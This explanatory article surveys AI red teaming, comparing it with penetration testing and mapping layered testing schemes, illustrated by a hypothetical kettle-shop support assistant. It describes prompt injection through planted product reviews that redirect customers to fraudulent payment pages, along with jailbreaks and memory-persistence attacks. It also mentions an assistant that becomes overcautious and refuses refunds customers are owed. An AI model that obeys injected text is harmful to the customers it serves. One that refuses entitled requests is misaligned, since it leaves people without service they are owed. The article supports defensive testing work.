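# Red teaming AI systems in layers, and mapping the findings to MITRE ATLAS and NIST guidance

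## What is AI red teaming?

AI red teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI model, or of a product that contains one, to find flaws, harmful behaviour and ways to misuse it. Testers act as people who want the system to fail, and sometimes as ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. AI developers test their own models, companies test the applications they build around someone else's model, and outside specialists do this for both. When a test produces a failure, the team writes a finding that describes what went wrong, under what conditions, how often and how badly.

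Teams can then label the finding with an entry from a public reference, and two American institutions publish the best-known ones. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs federally funded research centres, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. The catalogue draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, according to MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, develops standards and measurement methods, including voluntary guidance on the risks of AI.

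### The parts of an AI product

An online kitchen appliance shop might put a support assistant on its website. The assistant is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text. The shop rents the model from an AI company. The model alone contains no information about the shop's orders or warranty terms, so the rest of the product has to supply it.

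Suppose a customer asks whether the shop will replace a kettle that broke after ten months. Before the question reaches the model, the application puts a system prompt in front of it. These standing instructions, which the customer can't see, tell the model to stay polite, discuss only the shop's products and never promise a refund above a set amount. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?*, a training page for security staff, uses the older name "metaprompt" and warns that changing it alters the model's responses, so testers must repeat their exercises. The application also searches the company's files and adds the matching passages, such as the warranty terms, which are called retrieved documents. It may also add memory, which consists of notes it kept from the customer's earlier conversations.

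The shop has also given the model tools for tasks beyond writing replies, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. To use a tool, the model outputs a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out. Filters check the customer's message before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the customer, and block what the shop does not want. Many filters are small models called classifiers.

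An agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools as well as answer. A support assistant that only quotes the warranty becomes an agent once it can pay refunds. Whether or not a system is an agent, the model is one component among many. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes chatbots, self-driving cars and agents as one or more models inside many layers of traditional software. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes the model, which developers train on data, from the system, which includes the model and its data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces.

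Two kinds of attack on such products are very common. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its own rules, as when a customer manipulates the assistant into writing abuse that its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the shop's. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or the result of a tool. For example, an attacker might plant instructions in a product review, and the shop's search might later paste that review into a customer's conversation. The assistant could then send that customer to a fraudulent website, even though the attacker never interacted with the assistant. This works because the model receives the system prompt, the question and the retrieved documents as one run of text, with no reliable boundary between the shop's instructions and an attacker's. *Adversarial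 Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's classification of attacks on AI, lists direct and indirect injection separately.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. In the 1990s, specialists hired for similar work were called "tiger teams".

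AI companies borrowed the term "red teaming" from computer security. AI red teams existed some years before the current generation of chatbots, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which came out of a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes how the term then spread into regulation and public debate as a general strategy for finding problems in models.

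The term "red teaming" has a looser meaning in AI than in computer security, where it was used earlier. In computer security, a red team tries to get unauthorised access to a particular network or building, so success is fairly easy to recognise. The same is true of a penetration test, which is a narrower exercise. CSET observes that many people in AI call any group that tries to make a model produce unwanted output a red team, and that they have not settled what counts as "breaking" a model. Some also use the term for capability elicitation, which means testing a system to learn what it can do.

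### Competing definitions

US *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defines AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developers. It adds that dedicated teams usually do this work, using adversarial methods to find problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or unwanted behaviour, limitations, and risks of misuse.

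The definition came with duties for both government and companies. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for red-team tests. The Commerce Department had to make companies report the results of such tests on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. Until the department set its own criteria, the reporting duty was to cover any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the model learned mainly from biological sequences.

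President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as one of 78 items listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in NIST's online glossary still includes the first sentence of the order's definition, taken from a NIST publication on secure software development for generative AI. The entry omits the second sentence, so it doesn't mention adversarial methods or discriminatory outputs. An executive order of June 2026 brought back federal review of AI models in another form, but companies take part voluntarily, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

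Later definitions disagree with the 2023 text and with each other, most clearly about who may do the testing. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), define the practice as "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". They treat it as part of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the US government's general term for checking that a system meets its specification (verification) and serves its purpose (validation). Read strictly, the CISA definition excludes Microsoft's tests of its own Bing chatbot, which clearly counted as red teaming under the 2023 order. Ahmad and colleagues include both internal and external teams. Outsiders bring expertise that the company lacks and reduce real or apparent conflicts of interest, while insiders can start earlier and can work where trade secrets or legal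 constraints keep others out. MITRE also favours outsiders, but as a matter of policy: it recommended that the government require independent red teaming of high-risk systems before federal agencies acquire them. Requiring independence through policy seems more useful than writing it into the definition, because independence affects how far a reader should trust a result, and a definition that requires it excludes the internal testing that makes up a large share of what companies publish.

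Sources disagree on whether the definition should include accidental harm. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out that traditional red teaming means imitating an attacker, while the order's wording also covers tests without one, and warned against grouping different kinds of testing under one name. Microsoft defines the practice broadly, calling AI red teaming an umbrella term for security and responsible AI. Its teams look for failures that "benign" users would encounter as well as those that malicious users would cause. Most participants in the CSET workshop thought adversarial methods were essential, though the write-up notes that some people think the practice has outgrown them.

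Some of this disagreement goes away if we separate how the tester works from who is eventually harmed. A tester can push the support assistant as hard as any attacker would to find the wording that makes it give dangerous advice about a faulty kettle, but the person injured by that advice may be a customer who asked an innocent question. Software engineers have also long tested for harm that involves no attacker. Spring and Bawa cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software led to several deaths in the 1980s without any attack. The choice of definition still has practical effects because some references cover only attacks. Vassilev and colleagues expressly leave out failures such as inaccuracy that arise without an adversary, so a team that finds one needs another document to classify it.

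The remaining disagreement is over what to test. The 2023 order defined an "AI system" broadly enough to include any software, hardware or tool that operates even partly with AI, but its reporting duty applied to models. CSET found that most exercises also examine a single model in isolation, partly because testers have limited time. For the kettle shop, that would mean testing the rented model thoroughly and not testing the refund tool at all. Microsoft tests both models and applications. Early tests of the model show how people might misuse it and where its limits lie, in time to influence the next version. Tests of the application also test the safeguards that its builders have put around the model.

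MITRE extends the target to the people who work with the system and to its entire supply chain. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way of questioning plans, and that testing only what a company has already built misses this purpose. Their version covers seven stages, from the first idea, including whether the problem needs AI, to the system's retirement. A scope that wide is hard to distinguish from good management in general. Sinha and colleagues make a narrower and stronger case for testing whole systems. They point out that components that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination, and that a secure system can contain insecure components if the right controls surround them. For example, an easily fooled model does limited damage if its refund tool refuses any payment above twenty pounds, so it may be a smaller risk than a more robust model with an unlimited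 refund tool. Testing the models alone would then rank the two products in the wrong order.

### Four layers

Organisations divide this work differently, but four layers cover most of it. The unit layer tests one part alone, such as the model, a content filter or a prompt template. The integration layer tests the assembled application, in which the model works with documents, tools, memory or other agents. The security layer tests the infrastructure, access rights, data pipeline and supply chain around the model. The responsible-AI layer tests for harm to people, such as bias, unsafe advice or false information, whether or not anyone is attacking the system.

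The list mixes two ways of dividing tests, so it isn't a single sequence in which each layer builds on the one before. "Unit" and "integration" are what software testers call test levels, which describe how much of the system they have put together. "Security" and "responsible AI" are closer to test types, which describe the kind of failure they are looking for. According to the international syllabus reproduced in ASTQB's *2.2 Test Levels and Test Types*, levels run from individual components to complete systems, types concern particular qualities of the software, and testers can carry out most types at every level. The standards bodies ISO and IEC keep the same separation for AI in *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), which has one clause for levels and another for types. They added a companion document, *Red teaming*, to their work programme in April 2025, and its planned scope includes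 its own definitions.

One test can therefore belong to two layers. If testers plant instructions in a product review and the assistant issues a refund that its access rights should have blocked, the test is both an integration test and a security test. If they ask the bare model the same warranty question in standard English and in a regional dialect, and the dialect answer is worse, the test belongs to both the unit layer and the responsible-AI layer. A company that tallies its tests by layer will either count the refund test twice or omit one of the things it examined. Recording how much of the system was tested and the kind of failure in separate fields avoids this problem.

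## How does it differ from a penetration test?

The kettle shop may already pay a security firm to attack its website. This is a penetration test, an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a computer system to find exploitable weaknesses. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) divides such a test into four phases. In the planning phase, the testers and the client agree on rules and goals. In the discovery phase, the testers gather information about the target and compare its software with databases of known flaws. In the attack phase, they try to break in, often combining several small weaknesses to get further than any one would allow. The reporting phase runs alongside the others and ends with a document that describes each weakness, rates the risk and recommends a remedy.

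An AI red team could follow the same four phases, so the shop might ask its security firm to add the assistant to next year's test. Whether that would be enough depends on what the firm looks for, who it employs and how often it repeats the test.

### Penetration tests and conventional red-team exercises

Many comparisons don't distinguish penetration testing from conventional red teaming. Microsoft's training page, for instance, contrasts AI red teaming with "traditional red teaming", but describes the latter as testing for security vulnerabilities through systematic attacks, which fits a penetration test equally well.

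A penetration test looks for weaknesses in a system. A conventional red-team exercise also tests whether the organisation notices an attack and responds well. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, lists red-team exercises as an extension of penetration testing. In these exercises, testers try to disrupt the organisation's business as a real adversary would, and may deceive staff by email, by telephone or in person.

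The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) covers exercises of this kind at banks and other financial firms. Testers use current intelligence about likely attackers to imitate them against the firm's live systems. Only a small control team knows about the exercise; the firm's security staff don't. The exercise has no pass or fail result. Because of the cost, firms normally repeat it every three years, whereas NIST suggests that a penetration test once a year may be sufficient. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act nevertheless calls these exercises "threat-led penetration tests".

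At the kettle shop, a penetration tester might spend two weeks trying to reach the order database through the website. A conventional red team might try to steal customer records by any route, including phoning the warehouse and posing as head office. Despite the name, an AI red team usually tests one product, and the people who run it know about the test, so its scope is closer to a penetration tester's. CSET's *What does AI red teaming actually mean* likens prompt-based attacks to boundary or stress testing, in which testers push software to its limits to see where it breaks.

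The published literature on AI red teaming hardly overlaps with that on conventional red teaming. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. The conventional papers recorded no attacks on AI components, and none of the AI papers reported preparatory work with the client, scanning or vulnerability analysis. Commercial testers rarely publish their routine work, so the two fields may overlap more in practice than in the literature.

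### Failures and the people who cause them

A penetration tester succeeds by getting around a security feature, for example by reading another customer's order or taking over an administrator's account. An AI red team looks for such failures too, but it also treats some of the assistant's replies as failures in themselves. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) divides the impacts that Microsoft's AI red team looks for into security, such as stolen data, and safety, such as hate speech or content about self-harm.

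If the assistant tells a customer to open up a kettle while it is plugged in, the assistant breaks no access rule, so a penetration tester might have nothing to report. The shop therefore has to decide before the test what the assistant must never say or promise. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that people disagree about what is harmful, so testers need a detailed policy to judge against.

The two also differ in whom the testers imitate. In NIST's scenarios for penetration tests, the testers play outsiders who know little about the target, or insiders who abuse their access. Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users. When an attacker and an ordinary user receive the same harmful content, Bullwinkel and colleagues think the ordinary user's case is probably worse. That seems right for the shop, because the attacker worked to get the dangerous advice and knows what it is, while a customer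 with a sparking kettle may follow it. The shop's testers need to ask honest questions as worried, hurried or confused customers would, as well as try to trick the assistant.

### Repeatability, skills and severity

According to Microsoft, repeating a technique on the same input in a traditional engagement always gives the same output, while a generative AI system may fail on one attempt and resist the next. A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and the software running it usually picks among the more likely ones partly at random. One refusal therefore proves little, because an assistant that refuses a tester a forbidden discount may still grant it on the ninth attempt, and thousands of customers will together make far more than nine. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a non-profit software security community, calls for findings on agents to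 include the observed failure rate instead of a single pass or fail. The number of attempts needed is a statistical question that belongs with the testing of single components.

The two jobs also require different skills. NIST expects penetration testers to know networks and operating systems thoroughly, and to know how to evade detection. OWASP wants teams that test agents to combine such expertise with knowledge of machine learning. That knowledge need not be very advanced, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, hand-written attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better.

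Judging the answers can be harder than producing them. Bullwinkel and colleagues use language models to score simple cases, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but use subject experts for fields such as medicine. The shop would need someone who understands electrical safety to check the advice about kettles, and fluent speakers of any other languages its customers use. Some testers have to read a lot of disturbing material, so Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting their exposure and offering support afterwards.

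Bullwinkel and colleagues say the severity of a conventional flaw is usually easy to assess because testers can reproduce and explain it. A flaw that exposes the order database is serious whatever the shop sells. For the assistant's replies, OWASP says severity depends on the audience, any actions that follow and how easily users could find the same content elsewhere. One of its examples is a chatbot that a user persuades to quote a price. The failure costs the seller money if the quote is binding, and otherwise only causes embarrassment. The shop's testers would have to ask a lawyer whether the quote is binding.

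OWASP also weighs severity against likelihood, and warns against dismissing rare but very damaging outcomes just because testers seldom saw them. A high rate of rude jokes may therefore matter less than a tiny rate of advice that could electrocute someone.

### What a fix looks like

Suppose the shop's website has a search box and inserts whatever a customer types straight into a database command. An attacker can then type text that the database runs as part of the command. This flaw is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases. Programmers fix it with parameterised queries, which keep the customer's text separate from the command so that the database never runs the text as an instruction. Testers then repeat the attack, confirm that it fails, and can expect it to keep failing until somebody changes that code.

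In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warned security professionals not to treat prompt injection like SQL injection, despite the resemblance. A database has a built-in difference between commands and data that programmers can enforce, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can train it to prioritize the shop's instructions, or mark product reviews as untrusted, but these measures only make the attack less likely to work. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. Filters that block known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can reword the same instruction without limit.

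Jailbreaks have a similar problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work indicating that if a model has any chance of producing an output, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. Training can make an attack harder without reducing that chance to zero. They are still fairly hopeful, and expect prompt injection to become much less of a threat, as buffer overflows have since the early 2000s because of layered defences. In a buffer overflow, a program accepts more data than it has room for and ends up running an attacker's code. The comparison may be too generous. David C notes that some processors now label memory by purpose and enforce the separation, which addresses the cause of buffer overflows, but current language models have no such boundary to enforce.

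Flaws that can't be fully fixed are unusual in conventional software but common in AI models. Sinha and colleagues give two conventional examples, Spectre, which is a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks, which is insecure but too widely used to replace. Engineers patch against particular attacks, make others harder to carry out and add further layers of protection.

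This also explains why testers have to come back after the model changes. A programmer can often trace a software flaw to a few lines and fix only those. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, and nobody can identify the few that produced the bad kettle advice. Further training adjusts many of them at once, so it may reduce one failure and increase another. When the AI company replaces the model that the shop rents, the old failure rates no longer apply, even if the shop has changed nothing. Testing also has to be repeated when the system prompt changes.

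The shop can avoid some of this work by putting the fix outside the model, for example in a refund tool that enforces its own limits in ordinary code. Testers can check that code like any other and needn't repeat the check just because the model has changed. David C recommends such safeguards over relying on attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. These safeguards don't help with spoken or written advice, because no simple check in code can detect every dangerous sentence about a kettle.

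### When is the work finished?

A penetration test ends when the agreed time is up and the client has its report, whether or not the system is secure. NIST calls an assessment a snapshot of security at one point in time. Bullwinkel and colleagues go further and argue that the work of securing AI will never be complete. They recommend repeated rounds of testing and repair until a system withstands a wide range of attacks, an approach they used on Microsoft's Phi-3 language models.

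A company still needs to know when it can launch. OWASP advises teams that test agents to set minimum coverage in advance, meaning which parts they will test and how thoroughly, and to report what they left out. It also recommends testing for prompt injection regularly, and at least before each deployment. The shop can therefore test its website every spring, but it needs to test the assistant whenever the assistant's model, instructions or tools change. That could happen several times a year, so the shop will probably want to automate the repeat tests and save its specialists for new features.

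### CISA's case for using established software testing

Spring and Bawa, writing for CISA, argue that AI red teaming and the rest of AI's test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) are part of software TEVV, which engineers have practised for more than four decades. They answer three common reasons for treating AI as a special case.

The first reason given is that AI can injure people, but so could the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which had a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors are often hard to reproduce, and the lines of code responsible may be hard to find. Another reason is that AI must cope with situations its makers did not foresee. Spring and Bawa reply that automatic brakes must do the same with unexpected pedestrians and slippery roads, and that engineers already test them for this and build in safety margins.

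The remaining reason given for treating AI differently is that it is unpredictable. Spring and Bawa answer that ordinary software is unpredictable too. They cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will behave in some specified way. They also cite a flaw found in 2021 in NGINX, a popular web server, where changing a few bytes of input could give an attacker control of the machine. They accept that AI needs different tools and some adaptation, but see no reason for a drastically different approach. Organisations that set up a parallel process would spend time and money relearning what software engineers already know.

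This argument makes AI red teaming look somewhat less new than supposed. Testing for harm to innocent users is new to penetration testers, but brake makers have always done it. Random behaviour is also a matter of degree. The appeal to Rice's theorem is weaker, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program, and engineers can still prove useful properties of particular programs. Nobody can yet do the same for a large language model's answers to customers. The NGINX example also partly supports the other side, since programmers could correct the faulty code, but there is no equivalent line of code to correct when a model gives bad advice.

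Specifying how an AI system should behave also remains difficult. An engineer can specify how quickly a car must stop on a wet road, but if the shop tells its assistant to be helpful and never give dangerous advice, reasonable people will disagree about whether some replies comply. These differences affect how testers measure failures, judge them and repeat their work, but they give little reason to build separate institutions.

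For a product like the support assistant, where a single attack can pass through a review, the model and the refund tool, a combined team seems a better choice than separate ones. Some people do want separate institutions. Sinha and colleagues describe their view that AI differs in kind from software, so it needs its own centres for reporting flaws and its own reward schemes for people who find them. On this view, the habits of computer security could impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through the model or the software around it, and that conventional red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

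### What carries over

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the red teaming of generative AI as fragmented and without standard methods, and looks to conventional practice for help. The most useful thing to borrow is written rules of engagement. NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines these as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a security test. The rules authorize testers to carry out defined activities without further permission. In an ordinary penetration test, they might list the addresses that testers may attack and the hours when they may do it.

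For the assistant, the rules should also specify the model version, system prompt and tools, since a result applies only to that combination. They should state what harmful content the testers may try to produce, whether the refund tool can move real money during the test, and what happens to any personal data that appears. The shop's signature may not be enough, because the model belongs to another company. Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that the usage policies of leading AI providers often did not protect researchers acting in good faith, so the testers should get the provider's permission too.

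Disclosing a flaw in an AI system needs more planning than disclosing a conventional security flaw. In computer security, testers normally report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publish only after a grace period. A flaw in a rented model may affect every product built on it, and similar models from other companies may share it. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data. OpenAI patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same flaw. When no complete fix exists, the grace period can end while users are still exposed, so Sinha and colleagues suggest longer timelines and coordination among more organisations.

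A penetration tester checks a conventional repair by repeating the original attack, but after a change to the assistant, the testers should repeat the attack many times, with different wording, and compare the new failure rate with the old one. They should also ask the assistant ordinary warranty questions, because a model that has become more cautious about refunds may start refusing customers who are entitled to them.

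## How do published programmes divide the work?

A company planning tests for an assistant like the kettle shop's can borrow from several published schemes, which divide the work by the part of the product under test, by the stage of development, or by the steps of the tester's job. None of the main schemes uses the names "unit", "integration", "security" and "responsible AI" as a set, and no published standard seems to either. A team that reports results under those four names should therefore define each one.

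### Microsoft's models and applications

Microsoft formally set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 models and applications. In 2021 the team mainly tested the security of applications, but it has since increasingly tested for harmful content as well.

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* gives similar advice to companies that build on rented models. They should test the base model with its built-in safety system, test their own application, and test both before and after adding safeguards. Testing before and after roughly doubles the work, but it is the only way to learn what a safeguard contributes. If the shop's assistant gives dangerous advice in 5% of tests without a filter and in 4% with it, the filter does very little.

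Microsoft's testers describe their findings using five categories, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call a threat model ontology. Suppose a scammer plants instructions in a product review, and a shop's AI assistant then gives a customer a link to a fake payment page. The *system* is the assistant, including its search of the shop's files, and the *actor* is the scammer. *Tactics, techniques and procedures* form a single category. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, a technique is the means (here, indirect prompt injection), and a procedure is the steps someone else would need to reproduce the result. The *weakness* is that the model has difficulty telling the shop's instructions from the text of a review. The *impact* is the theft of the customer's card details.

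The actor can also be an ordinary customer who meant no harm, so the same five categories work for accidents. Separating weakness from impact helps the shop decide what to repair. The weakness that sent one customer to a fake page could also make the assistant reveal another customer's address, and a team that recorded only the impacts might treat these as unrelated problems. One weakness may also need several repairs.

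Although impact comes last in the ontology, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with it when planning. Testers ask what harm the product could do, given its abilities and purpose, then work backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. They can skip attacks that rely on capabilities a small model lacks. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the job and the budget to fix them. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that individual frameworks are often too restrictive, and invite other teams to use only the parts of their own framework that those teams need.

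### OWASP's three documents

OWASP has published three relevant documents in under two years, each structured differently. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers four areas: the model, the implementation, the system and runtime behaviour.

In the model phase, testers look for bias, toxic output and ways around the model's training, and check where the model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. The implementation phase covers what the builders added around the model, such as the system prompt, filters and the document store that the application searches. The system phase covers the remaining software, how it interacts with the model, and the supply chain. In the runtime phase, testers study how people and other AI systems behave around the finished product. At the kettle shop, they might check whether a clerk who is supposed to review large refunds approves whatever the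 assistant recommends. That test doesn't clearly fit any of the four layers, because the failure comes from the clerk and the assistant together.

OWASP also explains how one phase can save work in another. When testers find a failure in the bare model, they should check whether it still occurs in the assembled product, where a filter may catch it. They can test some parts without the model. For example, it may be quicker to test a content filter with handwritten examples of abuse than to get the model to produce some.

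The second document, OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, is a catalogue of individual tests. According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, OWASP released version 1.0 of the guide in November 2025. OWASP still classes it as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work. The project's files contain 32 tests: 14 of the application, seven of the model, six of the infrastructure and five of the data.

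This OWASP catalogue has no separate group for responsible AI. Tests for biased content, false information and toxic output are in the application group, along with prompt injection, while tests for harmful content in datasets are in the data group. A company that assigned the whole application group to its security staff would also be asking them to judge bias, which may be outside their training.

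OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on 20 October, follows a single engagement through eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described these phases in July, when a draft was open for public comment.

The testers begin by agreeing on aims and rules, then gather information about the product and map every point where someone could reach or influence it. In the exploitation phase, they attack the product. Under persistence, they check whether the effects outlast one conversation, for instance because the agent has stored something false in its memory. They then measure the damage, write up results that others can reproduce, and pair each successful attack with a way to detect it. Developers can also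 add these attacks to the automatic tests that run whenever they change the product.

OWASP's eight phases include the four that NIST uses for penetration testing (planning, discovery, attack and reporting), with discovery and attack each split in two. OWASP adds separate phases for impact and repair. The phases are steps in time, so a team could go through all eight at any layer, although it would have little to do under persistence when testing a bare model that keeps nothing between conversations.

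The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, from the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), combines the two approaches. It has three consecutive processes for planning, attacking, and reporting with improvement plans. The attack process includes a separate step for red teaming the entire system.

### IBM's four areas

IBM sells AI red teaming as a service. Thompson's *Evolving red teaming for AI environments* lists its four areas: generative AI applications, the platforms they run on, the pipelines developers use to build and deliver models, and the models themselves. Two of the four, platforms and pipelines, belong to the security layer.

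Thompson, who heads the IBM team that does this work, argues that companies give too little attention to applications, platforms and training environments, which often have access to their most valuable data. IBM has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument fits the kettle shop, where a thief would gain far more from the order database than from a copy of the rented model. Thompson also warns that testers who don't understand data science may wrongly report a system as safe, which is a reason not to leave the work entirely to conventional security staff.

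### Majumdar and colleagues' two levels

Majumdar and colleagues divide red teaming into a micro level, which covers the model, and a macro level, which covers the whole system throughout its life. At the macro level, red teamers examine decisions as well as software. During design, they might ask how customers could come to rely too much on the assistant. During deployment, they would check that a failed update leaves part of the service working, and at retirement they would look for customers' data in old backups.

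Findings at each level are meant to guide work at the other. If the shop learns that many customers ask about repairs, its testers should spend more time on electrical advice. If the testers find that the model often gives bad electrical advice, the shop should reconsider whether the assistant ought to answer repair questions at all. Majumdar and colleagues add a "meta" level for risks that arise when people, agents and organisations interact.

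Their proposal starts from the view that current practice focuses too much on flaws in individual models and overlooks how those models behave inside applications and affect the people around them. They also think red teaming is only for show unless someone tracks and ranks the findings, repairs the faults and checks the repairs.

The published schemes don't fully support the first complaint, since Microsoft, OWASP and IBM all go well beyond the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that attacks which work on a model alone may not work on the finished product. But a scheme only describes what a team intends to test. CSET's workshop is better evidence about practice, and its finding that most exercises examine one model in isolation supports Majumdar and colleagues. Their remedy is largely untried. They concede that methods from conventional security may not transfer to systems with such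 variable behaviour, and that nobody has yet built the tools to trace a risk from one component to another.

### The schemes compared

Against the four layers, the schemes line up as follows.

| Scheme | Unit | Integration | Security | Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Base model with its safety system | Application | Security impacts, in models or applications | Safety impacts, in models or applications |
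| OWASP's 2025 guide | Model; filters and prompts under implementation | Document search under implementation; parts of system and runtime | System; model origin and data pipeline under model | Bias and toxicity under model; over-reliance under runtime |
| OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* | Model (7 tests) | Application (14 tests) | Infrastructure (6 tests); much of data (5 tests) | No group; tests spread over the others |
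| OWASP's 2026 manual | All eight phases | All eight phases | All eight phases | All eight phases, where safety is in scope |
| IBM | Model safety and security | Generative AI applications | Platforms; pipelines | Part of model safety |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Micro level | Macro level | Macro level, mainly data, development and deployment | Both levels |

The responsible-AI column is the hardest to fill in, because most authors treat harm to people as something to look for in every layer. Microsoft's scheme handles this best, because its testers record the system and the impact separately.

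For agents, OWASP lists reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure and communication between agents as layers to cover. If the shop's assistant passed difficult complaints to a second agent, testing each agent alone would miss anything that went wrong in the handover.

### When each layer runs

Unit tests can start first, because the model exists before the application does. Ahmad and colleagues describe four points at which OpenAI can give testers access, and each involves a compromise. Testing a model without safeguards shows its underlying abilities while developers still have time to respond, but the model is harder to use and does not represent the eventual product. Once the model has partial safeguards, testers can check whether it refuses harmful requests. Later versions add protections in the surrounding system. The public is already using the product by the final stage, but only then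 are all the safeguards in place, including the monitoring of users' accounts.

The kettle shop rents a finished model, so its unit tests would begin when it compares models and drafts the system prompt. Integration tests can start only after someone has connected the search, memory and refund tool. Microsoft recommends running them, where possible, through the screens customers will use. If the testers use another route, they should say so in the report and consider repeating the test on the live version.

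OWASP's 2025 guide spreads the security layer across the schedule. The checks begin when a company acquires a model, covering the model's origin and any hidden malware. They continue during training, when an attacker might tamper with the data, and again once the product is running. A company that left all security work until just before launch could discover that it had built its product on a compromised model.

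Responsible-AI tests also run throughout, but testers change their methods along the way. Microsoft advises starting with open-ended exploration and recording anything troubling. The team then turns the results into a list of harms, with definitions and examples, to guide later rounds while testers keep watching for new problems. Starting with a fixed list would be faster, but testers would mostly find problems the team had already thought of.

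A team should move on to systematic measurement only after this first manual round. Microsoft stresses that red teaming shows which harms are possible, and that readers shouldn't treat a few striking examples as a measure of how common a harm is.

### Who runs each layer

The schemes rarely assign layers to specific jobs, but the skills each layer requires suggest a division. Testing a bare model requires people who understand machine learning, and testing infrastructure requires security specialists. IBM's team also includes consultants on cloud services and applications. OWASP notes that the experts on bias and toxicity, who test for harm to people, may work in a different team from those who look for tampering. It also says a mature red team should work regularly with legal staff, risk managers and incident responders.

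Microsoft recommends recruiting both testers with experience of attacking systems and ordinary users who had no part in building the product. In early rounds, a manager can give each tester a type of harm that matches their expertise. Once the application has a full set of screens, it may make more sense to assign testers to features, so that they don't overlook any. Swapping assignments between rounds brings fresh ideas, but each person needs time to learn a new subject.

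At Microsoft, partner teams run standard safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models, and the red team looks for harms the benchmarks don't cover. A small shop can't keep several teams, but it could rely on the AI company's published benchmark results and spend its own budget testing how the system handles kettles, refunds and the shop's customers.

### What a finding contains

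Microsoft's minimum record of a finding consists of the date, the input, the output or a screenshot of it, and an identifier that lets someone find the exchange again. Microsoft suggests that a shared spreadsheet is often sufficient, because testers can read one another's examples and avoid repeating them. A finding can be useless without enough detail, but asking for too much can overwhelm testers.

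OpenAI typically asks its outside testers to record the prompt and reply or the whole conversation, the subject area, a risk level on a set scale, and their reasons for choosing that level, according to Ahmad and colleagues. Two testers may rate the same reply differently, and their reasons help a later reader tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much the harm matters. Ahmad and colleagues expect records to become more complex as models take on images, sound, outside tools and longer conversations.

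OWASP's 2025 guide adds an assessment of the impact and a specific recommendation for repair. It also suggests four severity levels:

- Critical findings are immediate safety or security risks that need attention at once.
- High findings have significant ethical or operational effects and need a rapid response.
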